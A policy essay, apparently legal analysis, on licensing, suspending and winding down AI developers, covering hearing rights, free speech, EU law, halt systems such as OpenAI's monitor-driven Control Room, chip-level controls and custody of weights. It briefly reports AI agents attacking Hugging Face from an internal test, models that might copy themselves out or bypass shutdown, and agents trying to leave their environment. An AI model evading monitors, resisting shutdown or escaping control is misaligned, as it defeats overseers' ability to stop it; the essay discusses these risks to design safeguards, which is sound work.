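*Ralls* would help an AI developer when most of the case against it is unclassified, but would do little if the case rested on a secret test. That is a realistic possibility because President Trump's June 2026 order calls for a classified test of models' cyber abilities. A developer that learns only that its model failed cannot point out that the testers used the wrong settings.

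The authority could provide an unclassified summary and show the rest to lawyers and engineers with security clearances. In Britain, lawyers called special advocates see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded side, but they usually cannot discuss it with their client. That restriction is a particular problem in technical cases, because the evidence may contain a mistake that only the developer's engineers would notice. A reasonable compromise would let a court continue a suspension on secret evidence but revoke a licence only if the developer has seen enough to answer the main charge.

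### Whether customers may be heard

A suspension can hurt a developer's customers as much as the developer, but the Constitution probably gives the customers no right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), federal and state officials decided to stop paying for patients at a Philadelphia nursing home that did not meet their standards. Several elderly residents argued that they should have a hearing first, because a forced move could damage their health. The Supreme Court accepted that the residents might suffer, but held that the officials had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. The residents could choose among qualified homes but had no right to stay in an unqualified one.

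A business that has built its product on a suspended model has a weaker case for a hearing than someone who might lose their home. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, argued mainly that officials had exceeded their statutory powers. *O'Bannon* concerns only the right to a hearing, so it would not prevent that kind of claim.

Congress can give customers more rights to be heard than the Constitution does. Customers should not be able to argue about whether the developer broke its licence, because few would know anything about it and letting thousands of them speak could make the hearing far too long. But they know much more than the authority about what will happen when the model stops. They could send written evidence on which services would fail and how long a replacement would take, and a few representatives could speak before the judge chooses the sanction. The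 developer will often organise this evidence, so the judge should ask whether a customer has no alternative or has not looked for one.

### The free-speech objection

Some critics compare licensing a model to licensing a printing press. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing before a court has found anything unlawful. Programmers share ideas through code, a language model's answers are text, and the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak.

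Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, as speech. They think weights are unlikely to qualify, because weights are instructions to a machine and nobody can read them as an expression of ideas. Text that a person creates with a model would probably count as that person's speech.

Their main precedent is weaker than its reputation. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence, and an appeals court ruled for him in 1999. But the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The distinction between working software and expression is also harder to apply to AI models than to encryption. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose lift shafts are functional even though its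 design is expressive, but they acknowledge the reply that a language model's function is to produce expression.

They conclude that licensing would probably survive even if the First Amendment applies, because good procedures can protect developers. The usual standard for those procedures comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censors could delay a film for too long without going to court. It held that censors must quickly either grant a licence or ask a judge to forbid the film. They must also prove that the film is unprotected, and the judge must decide promptly.

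A 14-day limit on the authority's own suspensions, followed by a court case in which the authority has the burden of proof, would nearly meet those requirements. The same deadlines should apply when the authority refuses to let a developer release a new model. If the authority could leave a request unanswered, the developer would be in the same position as Freedman.

Fair procedure doesn't make a licence lawful if it lets officials judge a model's opinions. An authority that suspended a model for criticising the President would lose, however quickly it went to court. The statute should therefore list the dangers that justify a suspension, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and exclude political bias and offensive answers. Some cases would still be hard, because a model that explains how a virus spreads is providing information that a textbook could lawfully print. The authority's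 case would be stronger if it could show that the model gives practical help well beyond what its users could find in a library.

### The right to be heard in EU law

European law gives a broader right to a hearing than US law, which requires a company to show first that it has a property interest. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to a hearing before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them. They may also see their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality, and the institution must give them reasons.

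The AI Act adds a minimum response time, borrowed from the EU's product-safety rules. A developer of a general-purpose model normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the European Commission acts against the model. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first but must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. These rules cover orders to restrict or withdraw a model, which the Commission's separate regulation on fines does not cover.

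The EU is also stricter about secret evidence, at least in principle. In *ZZ* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a man whom Britain had refused to admit on security grounds was entitled to know at least the essence of the case against him. Under *Ralls*, a party is entitled only to the unclassified evidence, even if it reveals little.

In Europe, the investigator and the decider are less separate. The Commission investigates a developer, decides whether it broke the rules and imposes the sanction, much as Wisconsin's board did when it suspended doctors. The developer can then go to the EU's General Court, which can pause the sanction until it rules but seldom does. A full judgment often takes two years or more, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

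## Stopping models that are already running

When a court upholds a suspension, running the model becomes unlawful, but the servers still answer any customer with a valid account because they don't check whether the developer holds a licence. Somebody has to switch the model off, so the order must reach whoever can do it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the legal check into the software. Each AI agent would have an entry in a register naming the person responsible for it, and the system would check the agent's legal authority every time it acted. Revoking that authority would stop the agent directly. No such infrastructure exists yet, and it could not control people who stay outside the system.

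For now, an order to stop a model takes effect only if people carry it out, and several people may control the same system. Perez points out that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. In July 2026 Hugging Face could remove OpenAI's agents from its systems but could not switch off the model behind them, because it did not know whose model it was.

### Six places where a model can run

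The June 2026 order showed that a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. The other times in this table are rough estimates.

| Where the model runs | Who must act | How quickly | How the authority can check | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Minutes to hours | Test requests from ordinary accounts; server records | Programs that agents have already started on other computers |
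| Cloud companies' servers | The developer and each cloud company | Hours | Test requests through each company; usage records | Copies with any company that the order missed |
| Customers' machines | Each customer | Days, or longer for isolated systems | Signed confirmation, then audits | Any copy that a customer does not switch off |
| Inside the developer's laboratory | The developer's staff | Seconds to hours | Inspectors on site; records of computer use | Forbidden work that resembles permitted research |
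| Published open weights | The developer, download sites and hosting companies | Hours or days for the main sites | Searches of public sites and hosting services | Every copy that somebody has already downloaded |
| Abroad or in thieves' hands | The developer for its own foreign servers; otherwise foreign authorities | Hours for the developer's servers; months or never for the rest | Help from foreign governments; intelligence | Usually the whole copy |

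Models running on the developer's own servers are the easiest to stop. Anthropic's deadline in June was 90 minutes, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The authority can check compliance by opening an account and asking the model a question, and thousands of customers will notice if it still answers. But a program that an agent started on a customer's computer may keep running without the model. The developer should therefore have to tell customers which tasks the shutdown interrupted.

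Customers can also reach a developer's model through cloud companies. When Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic restored it on its own platforms, and customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The authority should keep an up-to-date list of where each licensed model runs, so that it can cut off all access in an emergency without having to ask first.

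Some customers run a model on machines that the developer cannot reach, as the Pentagon does with Claude, so only the customer can stop those copies. A licence condition could require the developer to record who has them and to include a duty to stop running the model in every contract. A customer that depends on the model will not want to stop quickly, and the authority would have to take its word that it had stopped until somebody audited it.

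Internal use is harder to check than any other use of a hosted model, since no outsider can send a test request. It can also harm outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. An authority can't forbid all internal use, because engineers need to run a faulty model to find the fault. It would have to permit certain tests on isolated computers, and inspectors would need to distinguish those tests from ordinary research.

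The authority can only make an open-weight model less convenient to access. The largest open-weight models need expensive data-centre hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies. Ordering those companies to stop offering a model would cut off casual users, but not anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it.

Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, seems to have had closed-weight models in mind. In August, he called the bill urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The House bill covers a company that offers its model through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes its model's files may fall outside it. When updating the bill's definitions, the Secretary of Homeland Security would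 have to consider how developers make their weights available.

A copy abroad may be lawful. If the developer runs it on a foreign server, the developer can switch it off as easily as a copy at home. If a foreign customer holds it, the authority will probably need that country's help. A suspension order has no effect on someone who has stolen a copy, because they have no licence to lose. Blycha and colleagues, citing Anthropic research from October 2026, add that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, in which case a copy could escape without being stolen. The only dependable protection is to stop the weights from leaving.

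### Requiring the ability to stop in advance

A developer that has never practised switching off a model may discover in an emergency that it can't do so cleanly. The AI Kill Switch Act would therefore require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. These four abilities would be compulsory, unlike the bill's graduated measures.

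The bill would give the Secretary 90 days after enactment to issue the rule, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down. Companies might therefore have to build the controls before they had seen the standards.

Perez notes that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown". The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state", but lawmakers rarely specify what a safe state is. A definition matters more for agents than for chatbots, which only leave the user without an answer when they stop. If an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records, some of them may be in neither database. Perez compares such cases to a chemical plant, which operators shut down in sequence. A developer's shutdown plan should state which tasks an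 agent may finish, which it must hand to a person and which it must drop at once.

Under the bill, a company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify this through an audit, the system's operating data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. This is a strong provision because the Secretary couldn't rely on the company's confirmation alone. However, the government would need enough engineers to do the checking, and the bill doesn't fund them.

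The bill's fines are a weak way to enforce an emergency order. If a suspension costs the developer $40 million a day, as in the earlier invented example, obeying the order would cost twice as much as paying the maximum fine of $20 million a day. A company would have other reasons to obey, including its reputation and its next licence application, but the fine should still be at least as large as the income from the model. The bill also provides a better remedy, since it lets the Attorney General ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". A judge could then order the company to stop and punish it for contempt if it did not.

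### OpenAI's 35-second halt system

The best public example of a halt system is one that OpenAI described in November 2026. It is a central system that tracks the company's research work and can stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a task. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alert or pause the task, depending on the risk. To stop a task, the monitoring system sends the task's identity number to Control Room. The task needs permission each time the model produces more output, and the system refuses its next request. The stop can be delayed because the computers store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking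 each request afresh. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

Control Room also fails closed, meaning that it refuses all requests if it breaks down or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. It covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice the danger and decide to act. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) links the new system to an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop. A faster switch would not have shortened the four days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack, though better monitoring might have.

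People can also fail to use a switch that works. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 in which an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. A developer needs drills and named staff with the authority to stop a model at night without first finding an executive.

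Control Room does not cover the models that OpenAI offers to the public. According to 凤凰网, those run on a more centralised system with its own procedures for withdrawing a model and handling emergencies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards. A suspension order should therefore state which of these stages it covers. If it mentioned only "deployment", the company could argue that its researchers were free to carry on.

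The system also can't undo what a model has already done, and it has no effect on copies outside OpenAI's computers. No law requires OpenAI to keep the system, or to honour its promise to halt development of a model that reaches its "critical" level of risk until it has suitable safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary. A licence condition could make both legal duties. The authority could then test the 35-second figure, for example by ordering a halt without warning and timing it.

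### Cloud companies and chips

If a developer ignores a suspension, the authority could turn to the company that supplies its computers. Perez proposes emergency powers to order a stop at the supplier level, and a duty to maintain the ability to stop AI agents at every site where somebody can halt them. There are only a few large cloud companies, and they can disconnect a suspended developer's machines without its cooperation.

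A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents, but it may not know which model is running on them. To be sure of stopping one model, it might have to disconnect all of the developer's machines, including those running models that the authority had not suspended. Doing so could also interrupt a hospital's work without warning. The authority should therefore go to the cloud company only after the developer has missed a deadline, unless the danger is immediate. Where developers own their data centres, the authority would need a court order and inspectors.

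AI chips themselves could eventually enforce a suspension. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that would monitor everything going in or out. The second processor could block certain computations, such as training runs above a set size, unless the owner had an unexpired licence. It could also disable the chip unless the owner installed regular updates, for example every three months. If someone interfered with the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys.

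A licence that expires reverses the usual problem of enforcement. The authority would not have to find the chips and switch them off, because they would stop when it declined to renew. But three months is far too slow for an emergency. Suppose renewal dates are spread evenly across a 90-day cycle and the authority stops renewing today:

share of chips still running after *t* days = 1 − *t*/90

After 14 days, the length suggested earlier for an emergency suspension, 84% of the chips would still be running, and after 45 days half would be. Daily renewal would solve this, but a fault at the licensing office could then stop every chip in the country within a day. Petrie and colleagues would make the renewal interval adjustable. A long interval seems sensible for ordinary use, with the authority relying on other methods when it needs to act quickly.

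Encrypted weights may be more useful than expiring licences for models already in service. The same devices could encrypt a model so that only particular approved chips could decrypt it. A developer could then let customers run the model on their own machines without giving them a file that works elsewhere, and a thief who copied the encrypted file could not run it. This would help with two of the hardest cases in the table, but only for copies made after the system was in place.

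The technology is not ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they write that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. The enclosure would have to resist governments as well as criminals. The scheme could govern only the most advanced AI, and existing chips would stay in use for years without it. Companies already sell chips with some of the necessary encryption, but Congress should not write a licensing law that depends on the rest of the technology.

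Whoever controls the renewals would also have great power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control the rules, and they want the design to be open to public inspection. A licensing authority that could stop computers by letting a licence lapse would need at least as much independent review as one that has to issue an order, because officials could otherwise avoid a hearing by doing nothing.

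### Keeping or deleting the weights

Once the model has stopped, the authority must decide what happens to the weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve them. American consumer law offers a precedent for requiring the company to delete them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models as well as the pictures, and confirm this in a sworn statement. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the algorithms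 it had built with the data. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters, agreed to a similar requirement in 2023.

The FTC required deletion because it believed a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. A company that deletes only the data keeps the model it collected the data to build. All three cases settled, so they don't show how far a court would let the FTC go if a company contested deletion.

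That reasoning fits a licensing case only when the breach produced the model, for example if a developer trained it on stolen medical records or in a run the authority had forbidden. A developer suspended for weak security did not get its model through the breach. Deletion would also be a far heavier penalty than it was for a photo app, because the developer could not recover the cost of training if it won its appeal.

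There are also practical reasons to wait before deleting a model. The judge will need it at the hearing, and the engineers need it to find the fault. But a preserved model can be stolen, and the company holding it may be losing its security staff.

During a suspension, it is probably best to keep one encrypted copy of the model offline, with the developer and an independent custodian each holding part of the key. The developer could use a second copy for approved repair work. The authority should consider deleting the model only after the licence has been revoked and all appeals have ended, and only if the model is too dangerous for anyone to run or the developer has no right to it. In other cases, selling the model to another licensed company may be better.

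Deletion is also difficult to prove. An inspector can watch a developer erase a file and use its digital fingerprint to confirm that it was the right one, but can't confirm that no other copy exists. Everalbum's sworn statement did not solve that problem, though it meant somebody could be prosecuted for lying. The authority would need the developer's records of every copy it had made, and should start requiring those records long before any dispute. The order would also have to cover models the developer had derived from the forbidden one, or the developer could keep most of what it was supposed to lose.

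### Suspended drivers who keep driving

Driving provides the best evidence on whether people obey a suspension they could ignore, because suspended drivers usually keep their cars. People often claim that most suspended drivers still drive, and some put the share as high as three-quarters.

The claim goes back to studies by California's motor vehicle department. *Driving Under Suspension and Revocation* (van Oldenbeek and Coppin, 1965) used six years of official records to count drivers who had a crash or a traffic conviction while their licences were suspended or revoked. *Suspension and Revocation Effects on the DUI Offender* (Hagen, McConnell and Williams, 1980) surveyed drink-drivers by mail as they were getting their licences back. For *Observational Study of the Extent of Driving While Suspended for Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (McCartt, Geary and Nissen, 2002), professional investigators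 secretly watched suspended drivers in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, and Bergen County, New Jersey.

| Study | Drivers | Method | Share found to have driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Oldenbeek and Coppin | 1,326 negligent drivers | Crashes and convictions on record | 33% of suspended drivers, 68% of revoked drivers |
| Hagen and colleagues | 2,500 drink-drivers sent a questionnaire | Drivers' own answers | 55% to 84%, depending on the group |
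| McCartt and colleagues | 93 first-time drink-driving offenders | Two four-hour observations of each | 53% in Milwaukee, 22% in Bergen County |

Each method has a weakness. Official records miss anyone who drives without crashing or being stopped by the police. In the study by Hagen and colleagues, only 49% of those who admitted driving had any entry on their record from that time. The questionnaire missed people who never tried to get their licences back, who may be the least obedient. The investigators watched each subject for only eight hours, and many stayed at home. Of those who went out, 88% in Milwaukee and 36% in Bergen County drove.

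The claim that most suspended drivers keep driving is true of some groups and false of others. The higher figures for revoked drivers don't prove that revocation works less well than suspension. Revoked drivers had worse histories, and in the drink-driving study they lost their licences for three years instead of one, so they had more time to be tempted to drive and to be caught.

Suspension still changed how people drove, so a sanction can be worth having even if many people violate it. Of those who admitted to Hagen and colleagues that they had driven while suspended, over 65% said they drove less and most said they drove more carefully, although 74% had driven more than 20 times. Investigators in Bergen County saw 25% of the drivers who later regained their licences drive during the suspension, and 54% drive afterwards.

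The difference between the two places is the most useful finding for AI. In New Jersey, a driver caught during a drink-driving suspension faced 10 to 90 days in jail, at least another year without a licence and the loss of the vehicle's registration. Wisconsin had no mandatory minimum penalty. Drivers in New Jersey also thought they were much more likely to be caught than drivers in Wisconsin did. McCartt and colleagues attribute the gap partly to these differences. The drivers' records may also explain some of it, since 67% of the Milwaukee group had already had another suspension in the previous five years, against 17% in Bergen County.

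Severe penalties may matter less than detection. The 1965 study found little relationship between how often people drove illegally and how severely the courts punished them. It also found that of every 100 possible convictions for driving while suspended or revoked, only 44 were for that offence and the other 56 were for something less serious. An AI authority should treat running a suspended model as a serious breach, even if the model caused no harm.

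Whether a developer obeys a suspension may also depend on why it was suspended. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center, about 34% of drivers suspended for road safety reasons commit a moving violation while suspended, compared with about 7% of those suspended for other reasons. If developers are similar, a company suspended for concealing test results needs closer inspection during its suspension than one suspended for filing a report late.

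The comparison with drivers holds best for internal use, where the developer still has the model and the computers to run it, and outsiders can't easily see how it uses them. It also holds fairly well for copies on customers' machines. It fails for a hosted model that the public uses, because an authority can check within a minute whether the service is running. Unlike a driver, a company also can't break an order without the help of many employees, any of whom might report it.

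Exemptions can be abused. Wisconsin let many offenders drive for work, and in the Milwaukee study's group discussions, many of them said they had driven outside the permitted hours. An authority that lets a suspended model keep serving hospitals should expect some other customers to find ways to qualify for the exemption. It can limit this by approving named customers in advance and requiring the developer to report their usage every day.

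### Whether shutdown powers are useless or dangerous

CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a compulsory shutdown control is a deliberate weakness that attackers will exploit. It compares the control to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to gain access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since the chip threatened the secrecy of messages while a shutdown control threatens the availability of a service.

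For hosted models, this difference largely answers the objection. A developer can already switch off its own servers, as Anthropic did in June. The bill would require companies to keep that ability but would not give the government its own switch. An attacker who gained control of a company's switch could cause an expensive interruption but would not obtain the weights or users' messages. The risk grows as the control becomes faster and more centralised, so a company should require two people to approve a general shutdown and keep a record of every use.

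The objection is much stronger for chips and customers' machines, where a remote control might not otherwise exist. To address this, Petrie and colleagues design the mechanism that wipes a chip's secrets to be self-contained, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They also discuss a list of workloads that the chip would always allow. These ideas would reduce the danger, but nobody has yet shown that they work against a hostile government.

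The article also warns that banks, power grids and water systems would come to depend on models that officials could turn off. These services will depend on models with or without the bill, and models can also fail for ordinary reasons, so the services need the tested backups suggested earlier regardless. But the warning is a good argument against copying Control Room everywhere. A research system should stop when its controls fail, since the loss is a few hours of work. A hospital's system should switch to its backup instead. Perez makes a related point about escalators, which can injure people by stopping unnecessarily.

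Foreign customers are a harder problem. The article questions whether any foreign government would want to run American agents if their makers had to be able to shut them down remotely. The June order had already shown foreign users that they could lose a model overnight without any such law, and a statute with clear limits and prompt review would probably worry them less than a private letter. They would still worry, because the authority would be American and they would have no vote, so some will pay more for a worse model that their own government controls.

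Other critics doubt that the switch would work when needed. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the bill would rely on the cooperation of private companies, and reports concerns that models may one day bypass a shutdown. If a developer refuses to cooperate, the authority can act through cloud companies and the courts. If a model resists, the authority needs controls that the model can't reach. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform, launched by the chipmaker NVIDIA in September 2026, that can use separate hardware to isolate an agent if it tries to leave its assigned environment. Evaluators should test such controls with the most capable model available and repeat the tests for each new one, because controls that work on one model may not work on the next. If a model defeats the controls in testing, the authority should suspend its release and further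 training while it is still easy to stop.

The article in CyberScoop proposes that Congress instead require adversarial testing, stronger security and clear rules on liability. These measures would probably make emergencies rarer, but they would not stop a model that was already attacking a network.

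## Ending a licence and giving one back

When a court revokes an AI developer's licence, hospitals may still be using the developer's models, and somebody must still guard the weights. Nuclear and bank regulators have dealt with similar problems for decades. A reactor needs cooling even if its owner may no longer sell electricity, and a bank's customers need their money even if its managers can't be trusted.

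### How a nuclear licence ends

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission several grounds for revoking a licence. They include a material false statement, a breach of the licence or the rules, and any discovery that would have justified refusing the licence. The discovery need not involve misconduct, so a similar rule would cover the unreliable safety evaluation discussed earlier.

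After revocation, the Commission may immediately take back the plant's nuclear material. If it considers the case extremely important to national defence or public safety, it may enter the plant and run it before following the usual administrative procedures. If the public still needs the plant's electricity, section 188 allows the Commission, after consulting the agency that regulates the utility, to take possession of the plant and run it until the need ends or a new operator has a licence. In either case, the government must pay just compensation for using the plant.

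These powers are largely untested. An old Nuclear Regulatory Commission document reports that the Commission had never used them and that Congress had provided no money for compensation.

The rules for plants that close permanently have been used much more. Once the owner certifies that it has shut the reactor for good and removed the fuel, it may no longer run the reactor, but its licence to possess the site continues until the Commission ends it in writing. Until then the owner must guard the spent fuel and clean up the site, which can take up to 60 years. It must set aside money for the clean-up while the plant is still earning revenue.

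An AI statute should make the same distinction. If a court revoked a developer's licence, the developer would lose the right to train, sell or use models and would receive a narrow possession licence instead. That licence would require it to protect the weights, and the authority could still punish it for failing to do so.

### How a bank loses its insurance

Deposit insurance is separate from the charter that lets a bank operate, but few banks could keep their customers without the insurance. Section 1818 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) end a bank's insurance for unsafe practices, an unsafe financial condition or breaches of the law. The FDIC normally gives the bank's main regulator 30 days' notice, so that the regulator can try to get the bank to correct the fault. It then sends the bank the charges and holds a hearing at least 30 days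 later. Only the FDIC's board can make the final decision.

Money already in the bank stays insured for at least six months and at most two years, less whatever customers withdraw. New deposits are not insured. The bank must write to every depositor, and throughout this period it must keep paying its premiums and obey the rules for insured banks.

If the bank has no tangible capital left, the FDIC can suspend insurance for new deposits on ten days' notice while the case continues. It still covers depositors who did not know about the suspension or could not stop an automatic payment. Many businesses use AI through software that sends requests automatically, so an AI wind-down would need similar allowances.

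When a bank fails, the FDIC usually becomes its receiver. The FDIC takes control from the owners and managers, and can run the bank, sell it or move its business into a temporary "bridge bank". Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023. The FDIC had moved the bank's deposits into a bridge bank by Monday, and about two weeks later it sold the deposits and loans to another bank.

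An AI administrator could rarely work so fast, because models are less interchangeable than savings accounts. A hospital that switches models has to test the new one on its own records and retrain its staff.

### The steps of an AI wind-down

The wind-down should depend on why the developer lost its licence. If the model itself is dangerous, the developer must shut it down at once, and critical users must switch to whatever backup they have. If managers lied about a model that works well, customers can safely take some time to leave. The table shows a possible timetable for the second case.

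| When | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The authority files charges seeking revocation | The developer may not publish, sell or move its weights without consent | The developer, with inspectors checking |
| The court revokes the licence | Training, new sales and research use stop; an administrator takes control of the servers | The court and the administrator |
| Within a week | Every customer receives a closing date; critical users identify themselves | The administrator |
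| Within 30 days | Ordinary customers leave | The customers |
| Within 90 days, with one possible extension | Critical users finish testing a replacement and switch to it | The users, with help from the administrator |
| After the last customer leaves | The weights go into secure custody | The administrator and the custodian |

The developer's security and monitoring staff must stay until the end. Criminals can misuse a model during its last month as easily as during its first, and employees who are about to lose their jobs may know how to copy the weights. The administrator could offer these staff a bonus for staying and pay most of it only after the weights are in custody.

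The administrator should come from outside the company, particularly if its managers caused the revocation. An ordinary bankruptcy trustee would be a poor choice because they work mainly for the creditors and will want to sell the weights to the highest bidder. It may also be unclear what the trustee could sell. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) points out that a company's AI assets may combine its own code and data with components that it licenses or that depend on other companies' infrastructure. A licensed developer should therefore keep a current list of what it owns and what it rents, along with a wind-down plan like those that large American banks already have to file.

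A developer's bankruptcy could also limit the authority's power to revoke its licence. In *FCC v. NextWave* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Communications Commission could not cancel a bankrupt company's radio licences merely because the company had missed its payments for them. Bankruptcy does not normally stop a government from enforcing safety rules, so an AI authority could still seek revocation for unsafe conduct, but it should not treat insolvency itself as a breach.

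### Who pays

A developer that has lost its licence may have no money left for any of this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most of the AI start-ups it considers, and that their victims would probably receive only part of what they were owed. The largest developers have grown a great deal since. But the paper notes that such companies' assets are mostly intangible or consist of their staff's skills, and these assets would lose much of their value once the company could no longer use its models.

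The developer should therefore pay in advance, as nuclear owners do. A simple estimate of the reserve is:

reserve = daily cost of serving critical users × days of service + daily cost of security × days in custody

If service cost $3 million a day for 90 days and custody cost $200,000 a day for two years (both invented figures), the reserve would be $416 million. Fees from the remaining customers would cover some of that, but the authority should not count on them, since customers may refuse to pay for a service that is closing.

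The alternative is a common fund like the FDIC's, which banks pay for through premiums. It works best with many members. If there are only a dozen frontier developers, one failure could empty the fund, and careful companies would resent paying for a careless rival. Separate reserves are fairer, but they make entering the market more expensive for new developers.

### Whether a rival or the state should run the model

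If critical users cannot switch in time, somebody else will have to run the model. A rival developer has suitable engineers and computers, but it would learn its competitor's methods, and an industry with few leading companies would become more concentrated. Developers would also have a reason to accuse each other of breaches if they might get a competitor's model as a result.

The authority could reduce these dangers by giving the rival a temporary licence to serve only existing customers. The rival would run the model on separate computers and could not use the weights or the model's answers to train its own systems. This resembles section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act, which treats government operation of a plant as an interim measure until somebody has a licence to run it.

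The state is a more worrying choice, because officials could gain control of a model by winning a case against its developer. If the Pentagon could have taken over Claude's weights during its dispute with Anthropic, it could have removed the company's restrictions itself.

A government might also gain much of this control without a formal takeover. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that complete nationalisation may not be imminent, but that Anthropic's Mythos model sets a precedent for making custody, monitoring and coordination with government central to how companies release models.

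A government that must pay compensation will be less tempted to seize a developer's model weights, though a court would struggle to set the amount. The weights might have been worth billions of dollars the day before revocation, but their owner can no longer lawfully use them.

The eCFR's *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency* lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspend any licence it has issued, and order licensed facilities to operate, during a war or national emergency declared by Congress. An AI statute could add a similar safeguard by forbidding the government to run a former licence holder's model unless Congress had declared an emergency. Otherwise, a court-appointed administrator should run the model, keep the existing limits on its use and report to the judge. The administrator could hire the developer's engineers, who understand the system better than any rival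 or official.

### Custody after revocation

Taking back nuclear fuel works because inspectors can weigh it and notice if some is missing. But a thief can copy a model's weights without changing the original, so the custodian must keep as few copies as possible. The custodian should also collect partly trained versions of the model and the code used to train it, which would help someone rebuild it.

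A national laboratory has experience keeping secrets but belongs to the government. A private custodian is more independent but might be an easier target for thieves. One compromise is to store the encrypted model at a laboratory and split the key among the court and the two key-holders suggested earlier for suspensions, the developer and a private custodian. Any two of the three could open the model together. The laboratory could not use the model on its own, and the model could still be opened if one part of the key were lost.

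The court should review the arrangement every year after the appeals end. It could approve a sale, continue the storage or order deletion. The stored model will lose value as newer ones overtake it, and a buyer may no longer want it. Deleting it would then cost little and save the expense of guarding it.

### How many doctors regain their licences

British doctors who have been struck off must wait five years before applying to return to the register, and can then apply only once in any twelve months, under the Medical Act's section *Restoration of names to the register*. They must satisfy a tribunal that they are fit to practise. After a second refusal, the tribunal may bar further applications indefinitely, though the doctor can ask for a review of that bar every three years.

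Milroy, David and Ellson (2020), in *The outcome of applications for restoration to the Medical Register*, examined the 76 applications that tribunals decided between January 2012 and June 2020. The tribunals granted 23 (30%). The successful doctors had typically waited eight years. Sixteen of them had lost their registration for dishonesty, so tribunals evidently do not treat dishonesty as a permanent bar.

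In 51 of the 53 refusals, the tribunal concluded that the doctor lacked insight into what had gone wrong. In 42, it found that the doctor had not shown the fault was corrected. Out-of-date knowledge was a reason in only 13, even though these doctors had been away from British practice for at least five years.

Few erased doctors apply for restoration. Milroy and colleagues report that tribunals erased roughly 636 doctors from the register between 2012 and 2019, compared with 23 restorations over a similar period. Most of the erased doctors were not yet eligible to apply. Even so, restoration was much more common between 1858 and 1990, when the profession's regulator restored 42% of the doctors it had erased for disciplinary reasons. In the 1990s a doctor could return after as little as ten months, which caused such concern that a five-year minimum took effect in August 2000.

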